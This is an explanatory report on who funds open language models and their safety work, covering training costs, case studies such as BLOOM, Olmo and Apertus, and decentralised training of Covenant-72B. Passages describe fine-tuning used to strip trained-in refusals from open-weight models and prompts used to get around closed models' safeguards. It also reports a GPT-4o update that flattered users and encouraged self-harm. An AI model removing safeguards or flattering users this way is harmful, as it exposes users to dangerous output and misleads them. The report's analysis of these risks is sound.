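# Who pays for safety in community-funded and corporate open language models

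## What open language models are and who funds them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. Most people use them through a company's website or app, and the company keeps the model on its own machines. An open language model is one that anyone can download and run on their own computer, without asking the developer and usually without paying.

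Open models now lag the best closed ones by about four months, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open, and Chinese developers built seven of those eight.

Open language models are free to download, but someone paid to train them. Someone may also have paid to make them safer, for instance by testing what they will help with and training them to refuse requests for malware. A company such as Meta or Alibaba, a university, a charity, a government, or a group of volunteers who met in a chat room may support this work. People disagree about which of them can be trusted with safety, and the objections to volunteers and to companies could both be right. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety work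 needs steady investment, which volunteer communities cannot reliably supply. EleutherAI (2021), the best known of those communities, held that for-profit companies have reasons to play down the risks and to discourage outsiders from looking for them.

### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A downloaded language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, which engineers call weights. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, has 176 billion of them. The program turns a text into numbers, combines these with the weights through a fixed series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. The weights are set automatically during training, which has two main stages.

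Pretraining is the long, expensive stage of training. Developers collect an enormous body of text, and at each point in it the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The training software compares each prediction with the actual token, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual token more probable. BLOOM's developers trained it on roughly 366 billion tokens, and newer models are trained on trillions. The result is a base model, which has learned grammar, facts and much else but only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions.

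Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual steps. Developers train the model on sample instructions with good answers. They then ask people to judge the model's answers and adjust its weights so that it gives more answers like the ones people prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also add filters and other guardrails against harmful output. Chatbots refuse dangerous requests largely because of post-training.

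A language model's knowledge comes largely from pretraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that this knowledge is hard to remove afterward. A developer who doesn't want the model to learn how to grow a pathogen therefore has to act when choosing the training text. This means that whoever pays for pretraining also makes some of the safety decisions, whether or not they think of them that way.

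Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, using the same process and far less text. Anyone who has the weights can do it, and much of the value of open models comes from it. The Indonesian company GoTo turned a model from AI Singapore, a public research institute, into a customer-service assistant that works in Javanese and Sundanese. Masakhane, a grassroots network of researchers on African languages, took part in a project that fine-tuned Meta's Llama for 20 of those languages. A few thousand well-chosen examples can teach a model a new language or train it to stop refusing certain requests.

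### Open-weight and fully open models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer keeps private. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and documentation. People tend to call all of these models "open source", but the term is wrong for most of them. In ordinary software, the source is the text that programmers wrote, from which anyone can rebuild the program, and weights are closer to the finished product.

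DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that drew wide attention when it was released in January 2025, is only open-weight. An engineer at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, told Linåker and colleagues that his lab had set out to recreate R1's abilities and publish the data and training software, because DeepSeek had published neither.

Few prominent models are fully open. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the usual definition of open source software, has also written a definition for AI, which requires the weights, the code, and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it. In August 2026, Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases with that definition and found that none met the data requirement.

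Licences also limit what people can do with the models they download. Meta's licence requires people who build on Llama to keep the name, and users above a certain size must ask for separate permission. The Ant Group engineer could not get Llama through the official channel at all, because his identity papers placed him in mainland China. BLOOM came with weights, code and data, but its licence prohibits some uses, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, places it one step short of fully open.

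How much the distinction matters for safety depends on what an outsider wants to do. With the weights alone, researchers can run a model, examine its internals and attack it. Casper and colleagues credit the release of R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. But Tan and colleagues object that without the data and the post-training methods, outsiders can only observe what the model does and cannot verify the developer's claims about safety.

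Fuller openness also costs money. The National Library of Norway published all the code for its speech-recognition model, and a member of its AI lab guessed that two to four people had built on it. Making the code general and well documented would have taken staff the library did not have.

### What changes once the weights are public

Safety is different for open-weight models than for closed ones because users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies or monitor use from a central point. This is true whether the developer is a trillion-dollar company or a group of students.

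Some safeguards run outside the model, such as a filter that reads each request and blocks the dangerous ones. Someone running a downloaded model can leave the filter out. Other safeguards are refusals trained into the weights, and fine-tuning can undo those. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They think enough further training will defeat any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome.

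Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training by accident, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI. A firm that adapts a model to its own paperwork may make it less safe and never notice.

The contrast with closed models is one of degree, though. Users get around closed models' safeguards with cleverly worded prompts, and some of the research on fine-tuning attacks used the fine-tuning services that closed-model companies sell. The largest open models need so much hardware to run and retrain that Tse and colleagues think the danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, but a single graphics card may be enough for a small model.

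An open model is harder to recall than a closed one, as two OpenAI models show. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. Later that year it released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, which Casper and colleagues report is downloaded more than three million times a month. If that model had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have forced them to. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most open models are stored, can delete a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person will find another copy.

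A company with a closed model can keep fixing it for as long as it sells access, and can pay for the fixes from those sales. The developer of an open-weight model has to do most of its safety work before release, because much of its later work will reach only the users who choose to update. This is difficult for a project that depends on a single donation of computing time, because it will want to use that time for training.

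A company that runs its own model can also monitor its use, because it sees the requests that come in. It can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. When the model runs on somebody else's machine, the developer cannot see the requests or make users keep the hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-generated. The developer also learns very little about which harms occur, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether money spent on a safeguard did any good. Tse and colleagues rightly note that closed-model companies also see little of what customers do with the output.

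The lack of oversight is also part of the appeal. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own servers without sending patient records to anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that for models too weak to be dangerous, such benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept.

None of this depends on who paid for the model, but the funder does affect how much work went into it before release and whether anyone who has money and can be contacted is still around afterwards.

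### Five questions to ask of any project

Developers are easier to compare using the same five questions: who provides the money, who provides the computing power, who does the work, who decides whether to release the model, and which legal person is responsible for it. A legal person is a human or an organisation that can own property, sign contracts and be sued.

A model is community-funded if its money, computing power or labour comes mainly from volunteers, small donors or pooled contributors. It is institution-funded if its funding comes mainly from philanthropy, a university or public money, and corporate if one company paid for it out of its revenue or its investors' money. These labels describe only who contributed what. This report treats control and legal responsibility as separate questions because they often lie with someone other than the funder.

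One company typically funds and controls a corporate model. Meta, for example, pays for Llama, runs the machines, employs the engineers, decides on release and can be taken to court over it. Linåker and colleagues, who interviewed 17 developers from 14 open projects, describe the usual pattern in companies as one where outsiders can make requests after release and the company decides whether to act on them.

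They classify projects by who governs them, from single companies, through research institutes working alone or in consortia, to grassroots projects sponsored by either a nonprofit or a company. Classifying by funding instead would separate the grassroots projects by type of sponsor.

### Projects that are hard to place

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a Discord server for a few enthusiasts who wanted to build a public equivalent of GPT-3, which OpenAI had just unveiled but not released. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded the group. Contributors worked in their spare time, and most had no background in academic AI research. Google, which lends its chips to researchers for free, provided the first computing power. For a larger model, the group made a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company. EleutherAI told its members that "no money is being exchanged in either direction."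 CoreWeave would provide the processors, and in return the group would thank the company loudly, try to make a smaller version that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights.

EleutherAI's volunteers built GPT-NeoX-20B on corporate machines. In February 2022 it was the largest language model that anyone could freely download. The group made the decision to release it, though it had promised publication as part of the deal. EleutherAI thanked CoreWeave and, for a week before the weights came out, sent people who wanted to try the model to an online service that CoreWeave ran with a partner.

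Unpaid work wore out EleutherAI's contributors. The group later said it was hard to keep people when the work taught them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Several leaders left to join OpenAI or found companies. Stability AI, the company known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, helped the remaining members regroup. In early 2023 EleutherAI incorporated as a nonprofit research institute because, it said, most people cannot keep up cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour work week.

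The Decoder, a technology news site, listed the funders as Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave, the cloud company Lambda, the design company Canva and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. EleutherAI employs 15 people, some of them part-time, and about twelve volunteers and outside collaborators regularly take part. Its earlier models were community-funded, at least in labour, while its newer ones are funded by an institution whose first backers were mostly companies. OpenAI also started as a nonprofit, and donors have noticed that this status can change. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), Stella Biderman, who leads the institute, is used to foundations asking her, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?"

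Incorporation also established who is responsible for EleutherAI's models. Before 2023, EleutherAI had no incorporated body of its own, so anyone with a complaint about GPT-NeoX-20B would have had to find individual members, some of whom were known only by pseudonyms.

BLOOM is even harder to attribute to a single backer, because volunteers, a start-up and the French state all contributed. It came out of BigScience, a year-long research workshop with more than 1,000 volunteers from over 250 organisations. They wanted to develop a model openly and have it handle many languages; BLOOM covers 46, plus 13 programming languages. The French state paid for the computing power, and training ran from March to July 2022 on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. Hugging Face, the start-up, coordinated the project and had between 12 and 45 people working on it full-time.

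BLOOM was community-funded in labour, since most of the people working on it were volunteers, and institution-funded in computing power, since the state supplied the supercomputer. Hugging Face contributed a few dozen staff, but neither the volunteers nor the state could overrule it. Linåker and colleagues report that only Hugging Face dealt with the people running the supercomputer, and that its chief science officer had the last word on decisions. The volunteers had working groups and a real say in the details, and one participant from EleutherAI even thought the project had run too much by committee.

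Olmo is easier to classify. It is institution-funded by any definition, and its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), publishes data and code along with the weights. Ai2 is a nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up. Like a company, it has salaried researchers, one management and one legal identity, and its revenue was $206 million in 2024 according to ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, but it has no shareholders expecting a return. Donors and partners have influence, which Linåker and colleagues call soft power, but the institute makes the decisions.

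Apertus is a Swiss model built by two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Taxpayers fund it, while researchers and their institutions decide what to release. It came out on 2 September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and an updated version, Apertus 1.5, followed in July 2026. Its training text covers more than 1,800 languages. The developers set out to respect European copyright law, and they also published the data and training code, under a licence that allows nearly any use. Apertus belongs to a collaboration between existing bodies, and it is unclear which of them is the "provider", the party that the EU's AI Act holds responsible for a model.

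Other consortia face the same difficulty, and a written agreement helps. In OpenGPT-X, a German project with ten partners, the grant agreement specified which organisation did what.

Nous Research can be confusing to classify because it describes its models in terms of community and decentralisation but is an American start-up funded by venture capital. A model it trains with investors' money is corporate, however many enthusiasts gather in its chat rooms. If outside contributors supplied most of the computers for a model, that model would be community-funded. The label applies to each model separately, so it can change from one release to the next.

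Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition is a borderline case on the corporate side. Nvidia, whose chips train most large models, brought several AI companies together to develop open models jointly. The models are still corporate because each company's contribution comes from its revenue or its investors' money, even though the companies pool what they contribute. The phrase "one company" in the definition fits well enough if Nvidia bears most of the cost and publishes the models under its own name. If two or three partners shared the cost evenly, it would be as unclear who answers for the models as it is for Apertus, although the partners would have more money.

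The training of GPT-NeoX-20B, BLOOM and Apertus was not crowdfunded, and it is hard to find a well-known model whose training was. Tan and colleagues make a similar point about open source in general, which looks like a gift economy but tends to depend on sponsors, day jobs and subsidies. Covenant-72B comes closer than most models to being literally community-funded, though its participants contributed computers rather than money to train it over the internet.

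More often, a crowd gives time and knowledge. Cohere's nonprofit arm drew on more than 3,000 contributors for Aya, a project to cover neglected languages, and many of them joined because no existing model served their language. SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, collected over 60,000 survey responses on which texts are toxic, safety work that a company would normally have to pay for. But the first Aya model started from one that Google had pretrained, and SpeakLeash's Bielik models started from models by the French company Mistral. In both cases, a corporation had already paid for pretraining, the expensive stage, and chosen the data for it.

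To find projects to interview, Linåker and colleagues started with a list of 250 heavily downloaded models on Hugging Face. The list had no community-driven projects, so they added some by hand.

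## What training costs and who can afford it

The computing for a language model can cost a few thousand dollars or tens of millions, depending mostly on how large the model is and how much text it learns from. Engineers can estimate the amount from those two numbers before they start:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and "parameters" is another word for weights. The six is roughly the number of operations training takes per weight for each token. The program multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about four more.

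The formula leaves out some smaller calculations, so its estimates tend to be a little low. The larger version of Apertus, the Swiss universities' model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for this model, while the developers' own count in *Apertus* (2025) was 6.74 × 10^24.

### From arithmetic to dollars

Developers train large models on GPUs, chips originally designed for computer graphics. The H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second, the figure used in *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training models entirely on machine-written text. No training run sustains peak speed, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ai2 reached 41% of peak speed with the 32-billion-parameter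 version of its Olmo model. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% on a much smaller training run.

Contributors trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, over the internet on 1.1 trillion tokens.

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.75 × 10^23 FLOP

If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak, a training run of 4.76 × 10^23 operations would take about 330,000 chip-hours. A thousand chips would finish in about two weeks. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $660,000.

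This is an illustration. Covenant-72B's actual cost depended on which machines the contributors supplied, what those machines cost to run, and how much time they lost exchanging results.

Either assumption could be wrong by a factor of two or more. The assumed speed is a common guess, and *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) uses the same one to estimate its own computing. At EngGPT2's 21%, the example would cost about $1.3 million. The $2 hourly price is also conventional, and *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) reports that it is close to the 2026 median on-demand price for the GPU used in that project. But *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) prices Nvidia's newer B200 at $14.208 an hour, based on Amazon's rates. A B200 gets more done in an hour than an H100, so the difference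 in cost for the same work is less than sevenfold. A dollar figure is hard to interpret without an hourly rate, and chip-hours are usually the safer comparison.

Many of the largest recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion training tokens, so the formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $13.5 million on the same assumptions. If the model used every parameter for each token, training would cost more than 30 times as much.

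DeepSeek's previous generation, V3, drew wide attention in early 2025 because it seemed so cheap. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put its training cost at $5.576 million. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) compared the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported with standard formulas, which predicted about 2.5 million. That makes the cost believable for the training run it describes, though the run was only part of DeepSeek's spending.

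### What developers have published

Developers report training costs in different ways. Some give chip-hours, some give days on a cluster, and for others only the formula is available. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives hours but no price. Arcee AI, an American start-up, gave a single total for what it spent on its Trinity models, quoted in Interconnects' *arcee ai goes all in on open models*. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) counts the hours for retraining existing models on more text, images and sound, which is cheaper than training from scratch. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a two-billion-parameter model that a small lab trained on gaming graphics cards.

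In the table, "about" marks a cost calculated at $2 per chip-hour. The rows for BLOOM, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro use the formula and the speed in the worked example. The Llama row also assumes 15 trillion training tokens, a figure inferred from the total Meta reported for a smaller Llama 3 model.

| Model | Computing | Cost | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | about $0.5 million at H100 speed | Pretraining only; the older chips of 2022 needed more hours | Formula |
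| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | about $50 million | Pretraining only | Formula |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2.79 million H800-hours | $5.6 million | Final run, all stages; no earlier research or experiments | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 2.1 million H100-hours | about $4.2 million | The training run for this model | *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 6 million GH200-hours | about $12 million | Pretraining; the developers call it an underestimate | *Apertus* |
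| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | 56 days on 1,024 H100s | $2.75 million | All stages, with crashes and evaluation; not the work on the recipe | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 33 days on 2,048 B300s | $20 million | Four models, with salaries, data and storage | Interconnects; The Decoder |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | 250,000 GPU-hours | €500,000 | All training stages | *EngGPT2* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | about $13.5 million | Pretraining only | Formula |
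| Apertus 1.5, both sizes (2026) | 2 million GH200-hours | about $4 million | Further pretraining of existing models; no post-training or experiments | Xu and colleagues |
| Puro-2B (2026) | 22,500 RTX 5090-hours | under $5,090 | Active training time | *Puro-2B* |

Public funding doesn't make the computation for training any cheaper. The publicly funded Apertus 70B took about twice as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3 to train on a similar amount of text, mainly because it uses all of its weights for every token, while DeepSeek-V3 uses only some.

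Developers differ in how they get their chips. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), Switzerland decided to build a model because it had just launched Alps, a public supercomputer with about 11,000 suitable GPUs. The researchers needed a share of a machine that taxpayers had already bought, so they didn't have to raise $12 million for one training run. BigScience also used a publicly funded machine in France to train BLOOM.

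While Apertus 1.5 was in training, another project needed all of the Alps supercomputer for about two weeks, so Xu and colleagues could continue only at night and on weekends. Restarts, saving checkpoints and stalls cut the larger model's effective training speed by roughly 30%, and its training ended before it had gone through all the data they had prepared.

### Why the final run is only part of the bill

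Arcee's $20 million total is useful because it covers the whole project, including staff, data, storage and the smaller models as well as the training of Trinity Large. Before Trinity, the company had mostly adapted other developers' models, and 64 H100s were enough for that. Trinity Large was trained on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300s for 33 days, or 1.6 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the run would have cost $3.2 million, but B300s were brand new and surely cost more. At Amazon's price for the B200, it would have cost $23 million, which is more than the project total, so Arcee must have paid far less than that.

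Arcee trained its smaller models partly to prepare for Trinity Large. Lucas Atkins, the company's chief technology officer, told Interconnects that it built Trinity Mini to reduce the risk of the larger training run. Mini took about 45 days to train on 512 chips, and Nano, an even smaller model, took just over 30 days on the same number. Together they used more than half as many chip-hours as Trinity Large, though on older chips.

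Research that never reaches the final model can also use more computing than the work that does. *It's All Training* reports 16,044 GPU-hours, of which 6,145 went into producing the final collection of text and the rest into exploration. For Apertus 1.5, the logged training runs used about 2 million GPU-hours, while the project was allocated 9 million. Some of the difference went to post-training and evaluation. At $2 per GPU-hour, the logged runs would cost about $4 million and the full allocation $18 million.

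Repeated training runs also add to the computing a project needs. EleutherAI's *Pythia* (2023) describes a set of eight small models for researchers who want to study how training works. Training the set once took 136,070 GPU-hours. EleutherAI trained two versions of it and then had to train both again, which brought the total to 544,280 GPU-hours. A project that had budgeted for training the set once would have had a quarter of the computing it needed.

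The $2.75 million figure for Olmo 3 is more complete than most. Ettinger and colleagues counted every day from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, which came to about 47 days of pretraining and nine of post-training. Those days include crashes and restarts, as well as post-training runs repeated with different settings because nobody could tell in advance which would work best. The figure leaves out the earlier work of developing the recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. It also leaves out the improved version, Olmo 3.1, for which Ai2 ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. At the same rate, that adds about $226,000.

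Post-training usually accounts for a small part of the computing used to train a model. DeepSeek-V3's took 5,000 GPU-hours, worth about $10,000, which was less than 0.2% of the total. EngGPT2's share was under 2%. Olmo 3's was much larger, at nine days out of 56, partly because developers now use long stretches of reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. A group that can't afford to pretrain a model may well be able to afford at least the computing for post-training.

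Data is another cost not counted in the final run. DatologyAI, which prepared Trinity's training text, generated more than 8 trillion tokens of it with other models, on clusters of up to 2,048 H100s. The 33 days don't include any of those chip-hours. Atkins described DatologyAI as almost an extension of Arcee's own research team and noted that it would also benefit if Trinity was good, so Arcee may have got a better price than other customers would. The accounts in *It's All Training* likewise leave out what its developers spent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced the training examples for their text-generating models.

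Serving means running the finished model for its users. The developer of a closed model has to pay for this or charge for it. Using DeepSeek V4 Pro for the month of biology research cost $3,225 at list price, not much less than the $4,040 it cost to rent chips for the experiments. The developer of an open-weight model can leave most of the serving to others. When Xu and colleagues measured how fast Apertus 1.5 70B ran on six services, only one was their own. Leaving the serving to others is one reason a group with a single grant can publish a large model, but it also means the group earns nothing when people use the model.

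### What happened at Ai2

Ai2 had far more money than any volunteer project, but in 2026 its board still questioned whether the institute should try to keep up with the largest companies.

In August 2025, Ai2 announced $75 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's agency for basic research, and $77 million from Nvidia to work with four universities on fully open models for scientists (Ai2, 2025). The funding covers five years, or about $30 million a year. Ai2 released Olmo 3 that November.

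In March 2026 Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down. He wanted to do research at the frontier of large-scale AI, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. When asked why Farhadi couldn't do that at Ai2, board chair Bill Hilf said it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit." Companies were spending billions of dollars a year on computing, and the board had to consider whether trying to match them was the best use of donations. Hilf also said that Ai2 had full funding for all its 2026 plans.

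Farhadi went to Microsoft, where GeekWire later counted at least ten former Ai2 employees, including the former chief operating officer and the core of the Olmo team. They joined a group under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that works on what he calls humanist superintelligence. Ai2 called this "a small number of departures," which is fair for an institute of about 200 people, but six of the researchers GeekWire named are among the core contributors to Olmo 3.

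The chips for Olmo 3 cost a little over 1% of Ai2's 2024 revenue, which doesn't suggest that the institute could no longer afford to train models. But a nonprofit can't train at the scale of the largest companies or, presumably, match what they pay people who know how to do it.

Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Paul Allen left instructions to create. Ai2 used to get an overall annual budget, but now it has to submit proposals. People who knew the situation told GeekWire that this change contributed to the departures. The foundation said that Ai2's work and mission remained the same. Still, an institute that needs to reserve thousands of chips and keep a team together for a year or more can plan more easily around a budget than around proposals that a funder might reject.

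Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training and writes the newsletter Interconnects, left too. In his post *Farewell Ai2*, he recalled that he never managed to get another big post-training project started after Olmo 3. He also described the institute as a rare place between universities and industry and urged it to stay as ambitious as possible.

Ai2 has kept releasing models. The computing cluster that NSF and Nvidia paid for came online in May, and the interim chief executive, Peter Clark, said on the institute's website that open models "remain fundamental to what we do" (Ai2, 2026). On 30 November Ai2 began a week of four releases with Olmicro, five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They come with code, logs and copies of each model saved throughout training, so that researchers can see when abilities appear. Ai2 presents them as a modern counterpart to Pythia.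 The week's other releases were to include research and web-browsing agents and a model that works with images.

The largest Olmicro model is less than a tenth the size of Olmo 3 32B, but Ai2 may still be pursuing larger models. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), also from November, describes work on Ai2's training software for mixtures of experts, the design that DeepSeek and Arcee use for their biggest models.

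### Millions or billions

Lambert thinks Ai2's difficulty will spread. He wrote in Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* that "training relevant models is shifting to cost billions of dollars, rather than millions," and that few companies will be able to pay. As models improve, a developer can earn more by selling access to its best one, so it gives up more revenue by releasing that model for free. Lambert expects even the Chinese start-ups that now publish strong models, such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai, to run into financial trouble if they carry on as they are. He proposes that companies share the cost.

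None of the models in the table cost close to a billion dollars to train. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best closed models, and the formula puts its pretraining cost at about $13.5 million. The other costs could be several times as large. Arcee's project cost about six times what its final run would have cost at $2 an hour, and the Apertus 1.5 allocation was four and a half times the logged runs. If either ratio held for DeepSeek, V4-Pro would have cost less than $100 million in total.

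That comparison probably understates DeepSeek's costs, since a laboratory near the frontier needs a permanent cluster and a large staff, and runs more experiments than a start-up training its first large model. Lambert was also making a forecast about companies that are scaling up every stage of training. A billion dollars a year is a plausible budget for a laboratory that wants to stay at the frontier, but it is a poor estimate of what one good open model costs in 2026.

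Small models have become cheap to train. Puro-2B cost less than $5,090, which an individual could pay. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took a little over a tenth of the chip-hours of the larger gpt-oss-120b, so at $2 an hour its run would cost somewhat over $420,000. A university department or a mid-sized firm could find €500,000 for a model like EngGPT2. Lambert expects more companies to publish small models that others can adapt, and he left Ai2 partly to work on mid-sized models that do one job well at a much lower price than frontier models.

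Models that are cheap to train are not necessarily competitive, though. Puro-2B's developers compared it with Qwen2-1.5B, which Alibaba released for free in 2024. Most people who want a model of that size would do better to download one of Alibaba's newer ones, and the reason to train one from scratch is to control what it learns.

A hobbyist can now buy that control for a model with two billion parameters. A group training a model with 70 billion or more needs investors, a public supercomputer or many volunteers with good hardware, plus reserves in case the first attempt fails. Arcee spent about half of the venture capital it had raised on Trinity, according to The Decoder, and wrote that it didn't "have infinite retries."

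## How volunteers' computers are pooled to train a model

A group with no investors or supercomputer can ask volunteers to lend their computers. Scientists did this long before language models. Folding@home, which simulates proteins for drug research, relied on volunteers' computers, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts its peak at about 280,000 GPUs. At that peak, Folding@home was faster than the world's 500 largest supercomputers combined.

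Training a language model is harder to split among volunteers' computers. In a data centre, thousands of chips each process some of the text, then combine their results to update the model's weights after every batch. Home internet connections are far too slow for these exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way, at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second, would take about 5,000 years.

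Decentralised training uses computers that many independent contributors supply over the internet. It became practical for large models when researchers found that the machines could exchange results much less often. With a method called DiLoCo, machines can work alone for up to 500 batches between exchanges, and the model loses only a little quality. They can also leave most of the numbers out of each exchange.

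### One round of training on Covenant-72B

Covenant AI, a company that trains models over the internet, published Covenant-72B in March 2026. Its contributors worked in rounds of about 21 minutes (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026).

Every contributor started a round with the same complete copy of the model. Each contributor's machines then trained that copy for 30 steps on their own share of the text, processing one batch and adjusting the weights once per step. The 30 steps covered about 11.8 million tokens. The copies differed by the end of the round because each had been trained on different text.

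The software then subtracted each contributor's new weights from the old ones. This produced the contributor's update, a list of 72 billion small changes that would take up about 288 gigabytes at 32 bits each. To shrink the update, the software divided the list into blocks of 4,096 changes, kept the 64 largest in each block and set the rest aside. It stored each of the 64 in 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the block.

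Full block: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

Compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

An update compressed 146-fold takes up about 2 gigabytes. The software recorded what it left out of each update and added most of it to the next round's changes, so it would eventually send a small change that kept recurring.

Contributors uploaded their updates to cloud storage, and a program called the validator scored them. The validator measured the model's prediction error on a small sample of text before and after applying a contributor's update, and gave higher scores for larger drops in error. Testing everyone in every round would have been slow, so the validator tested a few contributors at a time and kept a running ranking, like player ratings in online games.

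A lazy contributor could copy somebody else's update, so Covenant assigned each contributor particular text. Honest training should improve the model more on the contributor's assigned text than on other text, and the validator gave a negative score to any update that did the opposite. The system also rescaled the updates so that an abnormally large one couldn't dominate the average.

Finally, every contributor downloaded the selected updates and applied their average:

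new weights = old weights − α × average of the selected updates

Each update is the old weights minus the new ones, so subtracting it moves the model towards the contributors' new weights. For most of the run α was 1, so the model moved by the full average. Late in training, progress levelled off and Covenant reduced α to 0.65. Once everyone had applied the same average, all the copies matched again and the next round could start.

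Computing took 20 minutes of each round and exchanging updates took about 70 seconds, so the machines spent about 94.5% of their time computing. At least 70 contributors took part over the run. On average, 24.4 of them were submitting updates at any time, and the validator selected 16.9 per round, with a limit of 20. Covenant kept more contributors than this limit so that a replacement was ready when someone dropped out.

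The finished Covenant-72B base model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, scored 65.6%, though Meta had trained it on nearly twice as much text. Llama did better on some tests of common sense, including HellaSwag, where it scored 84.3% to Covenant-72B's 80.6%. The two models learned from different data, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet.

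A model from 2023 is also a modest target. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026" (Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*). Covenant did demonstrate that contributors it had never vetted could pretrain a usable model of this size.

### Who could join the other runs

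Covenant-72B was permissionless, so anyone could join without approval. Earlier large runs required approval. In 2024, for example, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, with contributors it had approved. At most 14 of them took part at once, each with eight H100 chips. They exchanged updates every 100 steps, and each exchange took about eight minutes, so the chips were computing 82% of the time.

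Nous Research trained Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters, on a network it calls Psyche. According to Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche*, smart contracts coordinate the network's training runs "with no human intermediary." Smart contracts are programs that run automatically on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain. But Lidin and colleagues, who work for a competitor, list Consilience as open only to approved participants. If they are right, a person or company still decided who could take part.

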